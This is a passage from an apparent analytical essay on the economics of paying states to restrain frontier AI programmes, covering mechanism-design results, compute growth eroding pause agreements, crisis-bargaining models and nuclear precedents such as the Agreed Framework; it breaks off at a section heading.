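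In the two-deal example at d = 0.5, suppose each state's type is drawn again for the second deal. The buyer could then promise to pay every state 60 in that deal. Two states in three would turn out to be weak and make a profit of 40, so the promise is worth 26.7 on average in the second deal, or 13.3 now. The buyer could charge each state 13.3 in advance for the right to take part, which would bring its total gain to 86.7, compared with 80 if types are fixed. But a government would have trouble explaining to its parliament why it was paying a rival for the chance to sell its AI programme later, and it would have to trust the buyer to pay.

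Real programmes would fall between these cases. Suppose that one weak state in four becomes strong before the second deal, and one strong state in four becomes weak. A weak state that reveals itself then has a three-in-four chance of losing a profit of 40, so it needs 20 + 30d. A strong state that signs and leaves also loses something, because it might become weak and want an offer of 60. The types now separate up to d = 2, instead of d = 1. But separation gets easier only if types change a fair amount. Laffont and Tirole show that when a firm's type carries over almost perfectly, and types lie along a continuous range, a scheme that separates them all still does worse than one that treats them all alike.

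A state's type could change within a few years if its laboratories make or miss a discovery, or if a new government takes a different view of the danger. Finke expects governments' assessments of AI's risks to change faster than their views in other areas of policy. These changes affect each state differently, so a state's old choices become a worse guide to its new type.

### A clock that runs for everyone

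Growth in computing power would change every state's position. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind stop capability research but continue safety research. Both keep installing chips, and total computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed capability research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

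This matters because the other side has less time to detect and answer a breakout. Inspectors must therefore find violations faster, and in Gan's model both countries pay for that. Before monitoring costs, each country gains 1.5, in arbitrary units, by cooperating instead of racing. After paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating, each gains 0.64 at the start, 0.30 after a year and 0.04 after 18 months. Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, and after two years each country is 0.30 worse off than if it raced.

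Gan does not calculate what a state would charge for staying in, but the figures allow a rough estimate. A country that would have joined for nothing at the start would need about 0.30, a fifth of its original gain from cooperating, to cover the shortfall two years later. On these inputs, its reservation value is negative when the parties sign and becomes positive in less than two years.

The date when cooperation fails is far less certain than the direction of the trend. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and no evidence establishes how much the two countries value survival or control. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation fails after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If the two countries have equal computing power and one is six months behind, the catch-up time at the start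 is only 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. Cooperation eventually fails because chips accumulate during the pause. Making only chips that can't practically train new models, as some researchers have proposed, would remove most of that growth.

Finke's five-year term is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months. A buyer might review the payments every 18 months, but that would bring back the ratchet effect. After the first review of a five-year agreement, 42 months remain, so d is 2.3 if those months count as one deal. On the scale where a weak state's restraint is worth 100, the state would need a payment of 113 to reveal itself in the first 18 months, and strong states would accept that payment too.

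Growth that affects every state alike doesn't help the buyer as reshuffling does. If the cost of restraint rose from 20 to 40 for weak states and from 60 to 80 for strong ones, a state that had revealed itself as weak would still be the cheaper one to pay, and would still lose 40 by having revealed it. But the buyer can handle this kind of change without reopening the deal. Because chips are easier to measure than intentions, the parties could agree at the start on a formula that raises every payment as the world's stock of AI chips grows, and keep each state's place in the menu fixed until the agreement ends.

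Such a formula might also remove one ground for withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for withdrawal, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. If the treaty provides for growth in computing power, a state could hardly claim that the growth was unforeseen. The formula would not cover a change that only one state knows about, such as a new training method that doubles the value of its chips.

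## Is there a procedure that always reaches a deal worth making?

A procedure that always reaches an efficient deal exists when, as in every example so far, only the states have private information and the buyer's value for restraint is known. In the two-type example, the menu of 30 for half restraint and 40 for full restraint does this, and the buyer rejects it only because another menu earns it more.

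In practice, the buyer also has private information. A government that fears AI has reason to hide its fear, because a state that knew how much the government would pay could hold out for nearly all of it. When both sides hide what a deal is worth to them, in general no procedure reaches every deal worth making unless a third party adds money.

### What the theorem says

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one buyer, one seller and a single item that can't be divided. For AI restraint, the item is a complete halt, and the seller is a state that either keeps its whole frontier programme or gives it all up. The theorem has these conditions:

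- Each side knows its own value for the halt. It sees the other side's value as a random draw from a known range, and the two draws are independent.
- Every value within each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
- Each side's gain is simply its value less the money it pays (or the money it receives less its value), and neither side minds risk.
- Either side can stay out if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose by taking part.
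- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a halt in exactly the cases where halting is worth more to the buyer than continuing is worth to the state. This holds for haggling, sealed bids, mediation and any other procedure, because the revelation principle means it is enough to prove the result for procedures in which both sides answer honestly.

### Why honesty costs twice the gain

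Suppose a neutral agency asks the buyer what a halt is worth to it and asks the state how much it would lose by halting, then orders a halt whenever the buyer's figure is higher. If the state's payment rose with its own answer, the state would exaggerate. The agency can remove that incentive by paying the state the buyer's figure, which the state can't influence. The state then wants a halt only when its loss is lower than that figure. For the same reason, the agency has to charge the buyer the state's figure. If a halt is worth 70 to the buyer and the state would lose 40, the buyer pays 40 and the state receives 70. Each side gains 30, but the halt creates a total gain of only 30, so the agency is 30 short.

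That scheme makes honesty the best choice whatever the other side says. Requiring only that honesty be the best choice on average, against an opponent who is also honest, would be no cheaper. Suppose that the buyer's value and the state's reservation value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 (invented figures, in billions of dollars a year). If a state's reservation value is 40, the buyer's value is higher 60 per cent of the time, and by 30 on average. Counting the other cases as zero, the average gain from halting this state's programme is therefore 18.

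The state could claim a reservation value of 41 instead of 40. It would then get whatever a state at 41 gets, plus 1 more each time the two sides reach a deal, because it gives up 1 less. To keep it honest, the procedure must leave it better off than a state at 41 by about that much. A state at 41 must in turn be better off than a state at 42, and so on up to 100. These steps add up to 18, which is the whole gain. The buyer's steps also add up to the whole gain.

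Across all pairs, worthwhile deals create an average gain of 16.7. An efficient procedure would have to pay out 33.3, so an outsider would have to contribute 16.7 on average. For other ranges, let F(t) be the chance that the state's value is t or less and G(t) the chance that the buyer's is. The smallest subsidy is then

∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt

from the buyer's lowest possible value to the state's highest. The same integral over all values equals the average gain from every worthwhile deal. The subsidy therefore equals the part of the gain that falls where the ranges overlap, which in this case is all of it.

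### How much the best procedure saves

For the same uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best procedure without a subsidy makes a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the state's reservation value by 25 or more. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple game with an equilibrium that achieves this. Each side names a price in secret, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In this equilibrium, the state asks for two-thirds of its reservation value plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 8.3. If the buyer values the halt at 60 and the state's reservation value is 40, the buyer offers 48.3 and the state asks for 51.7, so they miss a deal that would have produced a joint gain of 20.

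| Procedure | Pairs that make a deal | Average gain per pair | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal, with an outside subsidy | 50% | 16.7 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 28% | 14.1 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50, if both accept | 25% | 12.5 | 75% |
| Buyer makes one final offer | 25% | 12.5 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | 12.5% | 8.3 | 50% |

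A buyer who can make a final offer would offer half of what the deal is worth to it. That creates the same total gain as the fixed price of 50, but the buyer gets two-thirds of it instead of half. The broker produces the smallest total gain because it earns money by restricting trade, and it arranges a deal only when the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost is at least 50. A state that offered to mediate between two AI powers in return for favours from both might have the same incentive to restrict deals.

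The best procedure misses more than two in five of the worthwhile deals but keeps 84 per cent of the gains, because the deals it misses would have been worth only 12 on average to the two sides. These gains exclude any benefit to other countries. If a halt also makes other countries safer, as those who propose AI agreements believe, the world could lose much more than 12 from a missed deal.

### When the theorem doesn't apply

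A fixed price solves the problem if the halt is always worth more to the buyer than to the state. Suppose the buyer's value lies between 70 and 100 and the state's between 0 and 60. Both sides would accept 65 whatever their exact values, so neither gains by lying. If these ranges overlap slightly, little is lost. With the buyer's value between 90 and 190 and the state's between 0 and 100, a price of 95 still keeps 95 per cent of the gains.

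The theorem can also fail if each side has only a few possible values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, here multiplied by ten, the seller's value is either 10 or 40 and the buyer's is either 0 or 30, with equal odds. The ranges overlap, but trading at 20 whenever both sides agree is fully efficient. Examples with two values per side can therefore hide the problem, because no procedure is efficient if every value in between is even slightly possible.

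Outside money works, but it gives the two sides a new way to cheat. Suppose an agency pays the state the buyer's stated value and charges the buyer the state's stated value. A buyer could then claim a value of 100, a friendly state could claim 0, and they could split the agency's 100. An outsider may be able to help without losing money on average. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* credits McAfee (1991) with showing that efficient trade can be possible if the two sides expect large gains and a third party with no private information can take the surpluses and cover the shortfalls.

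The two sides could also commit to a procedure before either knows its own value. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but in these a party that already knows its value may expect to lose by taking part. A state in that position would probably withdraw.

Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on how they value the item. They find that a realistic degree of risk aversion is enough, even when each side knows much that the other doesn't. Governments presumably dislike the risk of losing an AI race, but nobody has estimated how much.

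Who owns what at the start also matters. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that efficient trade can be possible if the two sides begin with equal shares of the item. A party that doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling has less to gain from overstating or understating the item's value. For AI, an agreement could give two powers equal quotas of frontier computing and then let them trade, instead of treating one as the owner and the other as the buyer. A real negotiation would also cover tariffs, chips and much else, which theory has only begun to address. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties negotiating over just two assets, which it describes as a minimal departure from the classical models.

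### Betting on correlated information

The theorem also assumes that the two sides' values are independent. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that a seller at an auction can often capture the whole gain if the bidders' values are correlated, because each bid is then evidence about the others. The seller attaches to each bid a bet on the other bids, which on average breaks even for an honest bidder and loses money for a liar.

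In the two-type example, a weak state gains 20 by taking the strong states' offer of 30 for half restraint. Suppose that after the state has chosen, the buyer opens a sealed estimate of its type that is right 80 per cent of the time. A state that took the strong states' offer gets another 6.7 if the estimate is "strong" and pays 26.7 if it is "weak". On average, a strong state breaks even on this bet and a weak state loses 20, which cancels its profit from bluffing. The buyer then gains 20 per state, the same as if it knew every state's type.

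The estimate could come from another state's declaration, since programmes that use the same published research and similar chips should have correlated strengths. But the bets grow quickly as the evidence gets weaker. If the estimate is right only 55 per cent of the time, the bonus has to be 90 and the fine 110. A strong state that told the truth would then be fined 110 in 45 per cent of cases, on a deal that pays it 30. No government would sign such a deal, and none could be forced to pay the fine.

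In theory, similar bets could also keep the buyer honest. But if AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the two sides' values could move in opposite directions, and a state that discovered the danger in its own laboratory would know something about what a halt is worth to the buyer. Each side would then have to treat the other's answers as evidence about its own interests, which the theorem rules out by assuming private values.

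### Which views of AI risk make a fixed price work

Whether the ranges overlap depends largely on what each government believes about AI. If both believed that anyone who built a more capable system would probably cause a catastrophe at home as well as abroad, a halt would be worth an enormous amount to the buyer, and the state would lose little or nothing by agreeing to it. The ranges would overlap so widely that almost any price would do. If only the buyer believed this, the ranges might not overlap, because the state would want at least as much as it expected to gain from AI economically and militarily.

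The ranges are much more likely to overlap if both governments see AI mainly as a source of power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the fear that powerful AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, letting it get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt this is possible, but argue that governments may act on the fear anyway. A state that feared such an advantage would see its own programme as protection against being overrun, and might value it as highly as the buyer values stopping it. If both governments saw AI as an ordinary, profitable technology, the ranges would also overlap, and often there would be no deal worth making.

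A limited budget can bring the overlap back even when the buyer values a halt very highly. The theorem assumes that the buyer can pay up to its full value, but a government that valued a halt at several trillion dollars could only offer what its parliament would approve. If that sum fell within the range of states' reservation values, some states would refuse it, even though the buyer would pay more if it could.

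Someone also has to choose the fixed price. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that in the standard trade model the parties can always trade efficiently only if both know that a trade would benefit them, and know that the other knows it. A state that suspected the buyer of exaggerating its fear would not be sure that a deal would benefit the buyer. And if one side sets the price, it will risk losing the deal to get a better price, like the buyer in the earlier examples who offered 20 and lost the strong states.

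### What the offer says about the buyer

An offer can also change a state's estimate of what it would be giving up. A state that places little value on its AI programme might value it more after a rival offers it 50 billion dollars a year to close the programme.

Suppose the state's reservation value is 40 but rises by half a unit for each unit the offer goes above 30. An offer of 40 fails because it raises the reservation value to 45, so the buyer has to pay 50. If the reservation value rose by a full unit for each extra unit offered, no payment would be enough.

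Patell and Guest identify a similar danger in a different setting. They consider a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, rather than a limit on building it. Some of the measures they discuss, such as tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes built on AI, could lead rivals to think new weapons were close and so speed up the competition. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because such measures are only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. A large payment for a halt would probably be stronger evidence, since its size would indicate what the buyer thinks the rival could achieve.

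The state also has to work out why the buyer wants the halt. The buyer may fear AI, or it may want to be the only country that has it. Patell and Guest's analysis suggests that a large upfront payment won't reveal which. They show that a peaceful country can't prove its intentions through costs that it bears whatever it does later, because an aggressive country has at least as much to gain from being trusted. It would bear the same costs and then break its word. Likewise, a buyer that wanted to dominate would pay for a rival's halt, perhaps more than a frightened buyer would.

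They think costs that depend on later behaviour work better. One of their more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. They warn that sums that look large today could seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer, and suggest that the amount at stake could grow over time. A buyer could also accept limits on its own AI programme, which would be a far greater sacrifice for a buyer seeking dominance than for one that feared AI.

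The amount of restraint the buyer asks for may also carry information. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, models threats that a state loses nothing by making. He finds that larger demands make a state seem more willing to fight for a better outcome, provided both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict. A buyer that demanded a complete halt might therefore seem more determined than one that asked for a modest cap, even before offering any money.

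### Deals that either side can leave

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the parties decide whether to take part before they know the terms, and then can't back out. Fey and Ramsay drop this assumption for states. In their model, two countries dispute something they could divide, and either can reject any settlement and fight, even after learning about the other during the talks. Both sides always lose something by fighting, so some peaceful settlement would always suit both better. This makes the problem look easier than bargaining over a trade that may not be worth making. Fey and Ramsay then ask what all possible bargaining procedures have in common.

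They find that the answer depends largely on what the countries are hiding. If each hides only how much a war would harm it, some procedures always avoid war. But if each hides its strength and war would do little enough harm, every procedure that lets countries refuse a deal carries some risk of war.

*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) argues that a procedure can always avoid war only if the thing in dispute is large enough to give both countries what their strongest types expect from war. If a procedure never leads to war, a country's answers affect only its settlement, so every type gives whichever answer brings the best settlement. All types therefore get the same expected payoff, which must be high enough to keep the strongest type from fighting.

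Suppose the winner of an AI race gets a prize worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and racing costs each side something, including the risk of an accident. If each side hides only its costs, even the strongest type, the one with the lowest costs, expects less than 50 from racing. Both sides therefore always do better with an even split.

Suppose that each programme is equally likely to be strong or weak, that a strong programme beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and that racing reduces each side's payoff by 10. A strong state expects to win 65 per cent of the time, so it won't sign for less than 55. Two strong states would want 110, and there is only 100 to share. An outsider could prevent the race by adding 10, and Fey and Ramsay describe how subsidies from a third country or an international organisation can do this. An even split would also be enough if both sides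 came to think that racing would reduce their payoffs by at least 15 each. In this model, convincing governments that the race is dangerous can replace paying them.

The relevant cost is the cost to whoever decides. Liu includes leaders who bear less of the cost of war than their citizens. If a race cost each country 20 but its leaders, who alone decided, felt only half of that, two strong states would again demand 110. Political penalties for backing down don't get leaders to reveal their type in a deal that always avoids war, because every type still chooses the answer with the best net result.

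Liu's reasoning also explains why the buyer in the earlier examples needed partial restraint to sort states. To get every state to sign an all-or-nothing deal, the buyer has to pay each of them 60, the strong states' price. If it offers less, strong states may refuse.

Refusing a deal also conveys information. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (Balzer and Schneider, 2022) studies deals that any party can publicly veto, which sends everyone back to an existing contest such as a trial or a standards war. A veto may suggest that the party is strong, which changes how its opponents behave in the contest. As a result, the best available deal may be one that some parties reject.

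One remedy is to have each party give its private information to a device that releases a less precise version only if somebody vetoes the deal. The other parties can't commit to ignoring what is released, and the release can make the contest that follows less attractive to the party that vetoed. With the right release rule, everybody signs and the device never releases anything. A neutral agency could do this for AI by holding sealed summaries of each state's programme, though states would need to trust it not to leak them.

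### When many countries would pay

A halt by one state could make many countries safer, whether or not they had paid for it, so each would rather let the others pay. Mailath and Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when members of a group hide how much they value something and can refuse to take part, the chance that the group pays for it can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if it is worth having.

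Suppose a halt is worth either 2 or 10 to each funder, with equal odds, and costs 5 per funder. The average value is 6, so in a large group the halt is nearly always worth buying. A funder that values it at 10 can claim to value it at 2. In a group of three, this might well prevent the halt, so the funder will pay a fair amount to avoid that risk. In a group of 100, its claim almost never changes the outcome, and no procedure can charge it much more than 2. The table shows how much money an efficient procedure would need and the most it could collect, counting cases without a halt as zero.

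| Number of funders | Average bill for all the halts worth buying | Most the funders would contribute on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 41.4 | 23.1 |
| 100 | 497 | 200 |

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several studies showing that the inefficiency disappears in ordinary markets as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Trade in computing quotas might become more efficient in this way, but the provision of shared safety wouldn't, because countries that don't pay for it can't be excluded. The example also understates the difficulty for large groups, because it assumes that any funder's refusal would block the halt. In reality, a country could refuse and still be safer if the rest went ahead. This favours a small coalition of the powers that expect to gain most, such as the one led by the United States and China that Scher and colleagues propose, over a fund with nearly 200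 members.

The rules about who may bid can matter as much as the number of bidders. When a member of the World Trade Organization breaks its commitments, the injured country may receive a right to retaliate, and Mexico proposed making such rights tradeable. Bagwell and Mavroidis analyse auctions of these rights and find that if the offending country can't bid, there may be no bids, even though other countries value the right. If the offending country can bid, either it or another bidder always retires the right. If a state ever auctioned a permit to train frontier models, the auctioneer would want to let the countries with the most to fear from those models bid.

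### When the price of refusing depends on who else signs

A state's reservation value also depends on what other states do. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) study a seller with one item whose sale would harm the buyers who don't get it. One case they had in mind was Ukraine's inherited nuclear arsenal. A buyer that stays away from the sale still suffers if a rival gets the item, so the seller can influence how badly off a buyer is if it refuses to take part.

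Suppose two countries each value a weapon at 10 and would each lose 30 if the other got it. The seller could sell it to one of them for 40, which is the weapon's value plus the harm avoided. But it can earn 60 by asking each country for 30 to keep the weapon off the market and announcing that if either refuses, the other will get it. Jehiel and colleagues show that when the harm is large compared with the value, the seller does best not to sell at all. If the seller knows everyone's values, this outcome is also efficient. If countries hide both their own value and the harm they would cause, the seller may keep an item when selling it would be efficient, or the reverse.

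A buyer of AI restraint can use this in reverse. Suppose that two states are racing, and measure everything against the result if both continue. If both stop, each gains 10. If only one stops, it loses 40 and the other gains 30. (These figures are invented too.)

| What happens if one state refuses | What the refusing state gets | What the buyer must pay each state to sign |
|---|---|---|
| The other stops anyway | 30 | 20 |
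| The agreement lapses and both continue | 0 | Nothing |
| The other continues, with enough help from the buyer to win | −40 | Nothing, and each would pay up to 50 to join |

The harshest threat is also the least believable, because the buyer would have to help build what it wants to stop. It might also provoke the preventive conflict that Patell and Guest worry about. The second rule is easier to believe, since a state that had stopped alone would want to restart. The buyer pays nothing here because both states prefer a joint halt to a race. If one of them preferred the race, the buyer would still have to pay, and that state would have a strong bargaining position if its refusal alone could end the agreement.

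The later paper *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu 2006) considers a seller who can also destroy the item, either because no one has bought it or as a threat to a country that won't take part. The threat is useful against a country that would have been happy to see an ally get the item. In the best auction for the seller, every buyer takes part, and each losing buyer's payment includes a correction equal to the effect on that buyer of someone else getting the item. The correction keeps this effect from influencing how countries bid. A treaty could similarly adjust each state's compensation according to which rivals were still building, so that no state had a reason to inflate its price out of fear that others would stay outside.

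These models assume a single item that only one buyer can get, but a trained AI model is easy to copy. *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (2020) studies the sale of data, which a seller could also give to every firm. The seller earns more when firms can pay to keep the data from their competitors. Under the paper's assumptions, the best rule sets a threshold for each firm and gives it either all of the data or none. A state that could release its model to everybody can therefore sell a promise not to share it, even if it plans to keep the model to itself, and a buyer may have to pay for that promise as well as for the halt.

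The nearest model to an AI agreement comes from climate policy. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2016) model countries that hide their costs of cutting emissions, benefit from one another's cuts and can refuse to join. They trace the failures of such agreements to the combination of hidden costs, voluntary participation and weak enforcement, and they find that simple menus of efforts and payments come close to the best possible agreement. An AI version might let each state choose between a strict cap on training, with compensation from a common fund, and a looser cap without compensation. The states that chose the looser cap would probably be the strongest, whose restraint the others most want. An important difference from emissions is that a small number of frontier programmes could account for most of the danger from AI, whereas a ton of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it.

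## Does paying for restraint create the programmes it pays to stop?

An offer to pay for restraint gives governments a reason to start or expand AI programmes, because a programme is worth more once somebody will pay to close it. The examples so far leave this out, since the states in them already had programmes when the buyer arrived. Adverse selection attracts states with weak existing programmes, whereas this effect adds programmes that nobody would otherwise have built.

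### Which programmes a payment encourages

The two-type menu offered 30 for full restraint and 15 for a quarter (all figures are invented, in billions of dollars a year). Without a buyer, a weak programme is worth 20 to its owner and a strong one 60. A strong state that sells a quarter of its programme for 15 keeps the remaining 45, so it still has 60. A weak state gets 30 instead of 20, and the extra 10 is its information rent. The menu therefore makes starting a weak programme more attractive. It makes turning a weak programme into a strong one less attractive, because the gain from doing so falls from 40 to 30. The table compares this menu with some of the other offers discussed earlier.

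| What the buyer offers | Weak state ends up with | Strong state ends up with | Gain from starting a weak programme | Gain from turning a weak programme into a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| The menu | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 for full restraint, to any state with a programme | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 for 20 units of computing power, or 68 for 100 units | 20 | 68 | 20 | 48 |
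| 60 for 100 units, and nothing for fewer | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

When a menu pays one type of state a rent, meaning more than its reservation value, other states have an extra reason to become that type. Under the menu, a state that could start a weak programme for 25 would lose 5 without the buyer, but gains 5 if it builds the programme and immediately accepts payment to give it up. An offer that pays only the reservation value, like the last one in the table, gives no state an extra reason to build.

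The table assumes that the buyer refuses states with no programme. If the buyer paid any state that promised not to start one, no state would need to build one to get paid, but nearly every country could claim 30 for giving up nothing. To avoid these payments, the buyer has to ask for evidence of a programme, which a state without one can get only by building one.

### A model of paying states not to arm

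Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, study a powerful state (the buyer) that wants a weaker one not to acquire nuclear weapons. The weaker state is either motivated, meaning it values the weapons for themselves, or normal, meaning they are worth nothing to it. It decides whether to build them, and the buyer sees neither its motive nor its decision. The buyer then either attacks or makes an offer in return for disarmament under inspection. The offer can be zero, and the weaker state can refuse it.

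| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the state is motivated | ½ |
| v | Value of the weapons to a motivated state | 20 |
| h | Harm to the buyer if a motivated state keeps them | 100 |
| b | Cost of building them | 10 |
| g | How much they help a state that the buyer attacks | 40 |
| a | Cost to the buyer of attacking an armed state | 30 |
| u | Cost to the buyer of attacking an unarmed state | 10 |

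The example's values for p, a and u are Benson and Wen's, multiplied by 100, and the other values are invented. In their model, a normal state's weapons do not harm the buyer.

Unarmed states and armed normal states accept any offer, but an armed motivated state accepts only v or more. The buyer therefore has just two sensible offers, nothing and v. If it were certain to offer v, a state would get v whether or not it had built, so it would save b by not building. But if no state builds, the buyer has nothing to fear and offers nothing. So when both sides behave predictably, no equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side gains by changing alone) contains a positive offer. Instead, either nobody builds, motivated states build and the buyer tolerates it, or everybody builds and the buyer attacks.

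Offers appear only when the buyer can't be sure whether a state has armed. In the equilibrium that contains them, both types sometimes build and sometimes don't, and the buyer sometimes attacks and otherwise offers v. The conditions for it are

u ≤ v ≤ a and v ≤ p × h

If v were above a, the buyer would rather attack than pay. If v were above p × h, it would rather live with the risk than pay. When v is below both, the buyer attacks with probability b/g, and the share of states that build is (v − u)/(a − u), which makes attacking and paying equally costly for the buyer.

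In the example, half of the states build, and the buyer attacks a quarter of the time and offers 20 the rest of the time. An attack costs the buyer 20 on average, the same as the offer, while doing nothing would cost it 25 if half of each type built. Normal states accept the 20 for weapons they would have surrendered for nothing, or for weapons they never had. This is adverse selection again, because the buyer can't distinguish normal states from motivated ones.

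But the payment isn't what makes normal states build, since they receive it whether or not they have built. They build because of the one-in-four chance of an attack, in which the weapons would help them. A few changes to the example separate the two motives:

| The buyer's position | Normal states that build | Motivated states that build | Average loss to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pays and never attacks | None | All | 50 |
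| May pay or attack, can't see who has built | Half | Half | 20 |
| May pay, can't attack, can't see who has built | None | 40% | 20 |
| May pay, can't attack, sees who has built but not why | All | All | 20 |

When the buyer can't attack, normal states never build. Motivated states build less often than they would without payments, because half the time the buyer pays them 20 for a programme they may not have. If the buyer can see who has built, it pays only those states, so every state spends 10 to build and collects 20. Inspection therefore keeps out states that only pretend to have a programme, but it also means a state must build a real one to get paid.

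The buyer loses 20 on average in each of the last three cases, so it has no financial reason to care which one occurs. A buyer of AI restraint probably should care, because a state that builds a frontier programme so that it can be paid to stop takes many of the risks the buyer wanted to avoid.

Benson and Wen apply the model to three states that kept their nuclear programmes ambiguous. They argue that the United States considered Israel at least as motivated as North Korea but worried less about its weapons, and so offered it nothing to disarm. India was also highly motivated and posed less of a threat to the United States than North Korea. By the 1990s, US intelligence estimated that India had enough material for 20 to 25 weapons. North Korea worried the United States more and seemed willing to give up its programme for payment. Attacking North Korea also looked very dangerous, as officials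 estimated during the 1993–94 crisis that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops.

This reading fits the three cases, but Benson and Wen infer each state's motivation largely from its circumstances and behaviour. North Korea went on to test a weapon in 2006, so it may have valued weapons more than the United States had thought. In the model, a state like that shouldn't receive an offer.

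### Settlements that reward arming

Settling disputes peacefully can encourage arming even if nobody pays for restraint. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two states that decide in secret whether to arm and then bargain over a prize. If they can't agree, they fight, which destroys part of the prize. The risk of having to fight another armed state discourages arming, so anything that lowers that risk makes arming more attractive.

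Suppose that the prize is worth 100, that a war destroys 20 of it, that an armed state beats an unarmed one seven times in eight, and that arming costs 14. (These figures are invented, and the results follow from the paper's formulas.)

| How the states bargain | States that arm | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Make demands without talking first | 60% | 36% |
| Talk directly, which settles one in twenty disputes between armed states | 63% | 38% |
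| Use the best possible mediator | 53% | 25% |

In this example, arming stops being profitable only when an armed state faces a 60 per cent chance of war. If talks settle some disputes between armed states, more states arm until the chance is 60 per cent again. War then becomes more common overall, because there are more armed states.

The mediator hears each side in confidence and sometimes proposes an equal split without telling an armed state that its rival is unarmed. The armed state accepts because its rival might be armed too. Unarmed states therefore do better than in direct talks, while armed states get no more than they would by fighting. Meirowitz and colleagues show that no institution does better than this unless it has money to hand out or its own sources of information.

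The effect of paying for restraint depends on who receives the money. In this model, a state arms if the gain from being armed rather than unarmed exceeds the cost of arming. Paying armed and unarmed states the same amount does not change that decision, paying only armed states encourages arming, and paying only unarmed states discourages it. A buyer that fears strong AI programmes would therefore do less harm by letting weak states collect the rent, even though it would pay them more than it needs to for their restraint.

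### What payments for nuclear restraint bought

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors that the United States suspected of supporting a covert weapons programme (Arms Control Association, *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*). According to the US Congressional Research Service (2001), the benefits promised in return included new reactors of a type less useful for making bombs, with a capacity of 2,000 megawatts by 2003. North Korea would also get 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year from 1996 until the first new reactor was working. The Congressional Research Service estimates the 1995 oil deliveries at 50,000 tons, but NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, gives 150,000 tons by October of that year.

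The deal's text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, describes the oil as an offset for the energy North Korea would forgo by freezing its reactors. The payment was therefore based partly on what the reactors produced, which is close to the idea of a reservation value. But it was not based on a full account of what North Korea possessed. The agreement postponed dismantlement, and a special inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites, for at least five years.

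The deal collapsed in 2002, before either new reactor was ready. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon in 2006. The United States and its partners had kept the known reactors idle for about eight years in exchange for oil, which they could stop delivering when the freeze ended.

North Korea had already received benefits for related commitments, according to Benson and Wen. In 1985 the Soviet Union promised it a nuclear power plant and more economic cooperation for joining the treaty. North Korea then resisted inspections until 1992, when the United States offered to withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea and suspend that year's joint military exercise there to win it over. In 1993 North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, and the Agreed Framework followed. North Korea seems to have learned to sell the same restraint repeatedly,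 a problem also discussed in the section on renewing deals. This doesn't prove that it built its reactors in order to be paid, since a government that wanted the bomb anyway might also have sold delays. Scholars disagree about which explanation is right.

Ukraine's case is simpler because it inherited its nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, so paying it to give them up couldn't have caused it to build them. In 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, financial help and security assurances, and the last ones left in 1996. But Russia, which had given some of those assurances, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A state asked to give up its AI programme may therefore want benefits it can keep.

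### Buying out a programme before it exists

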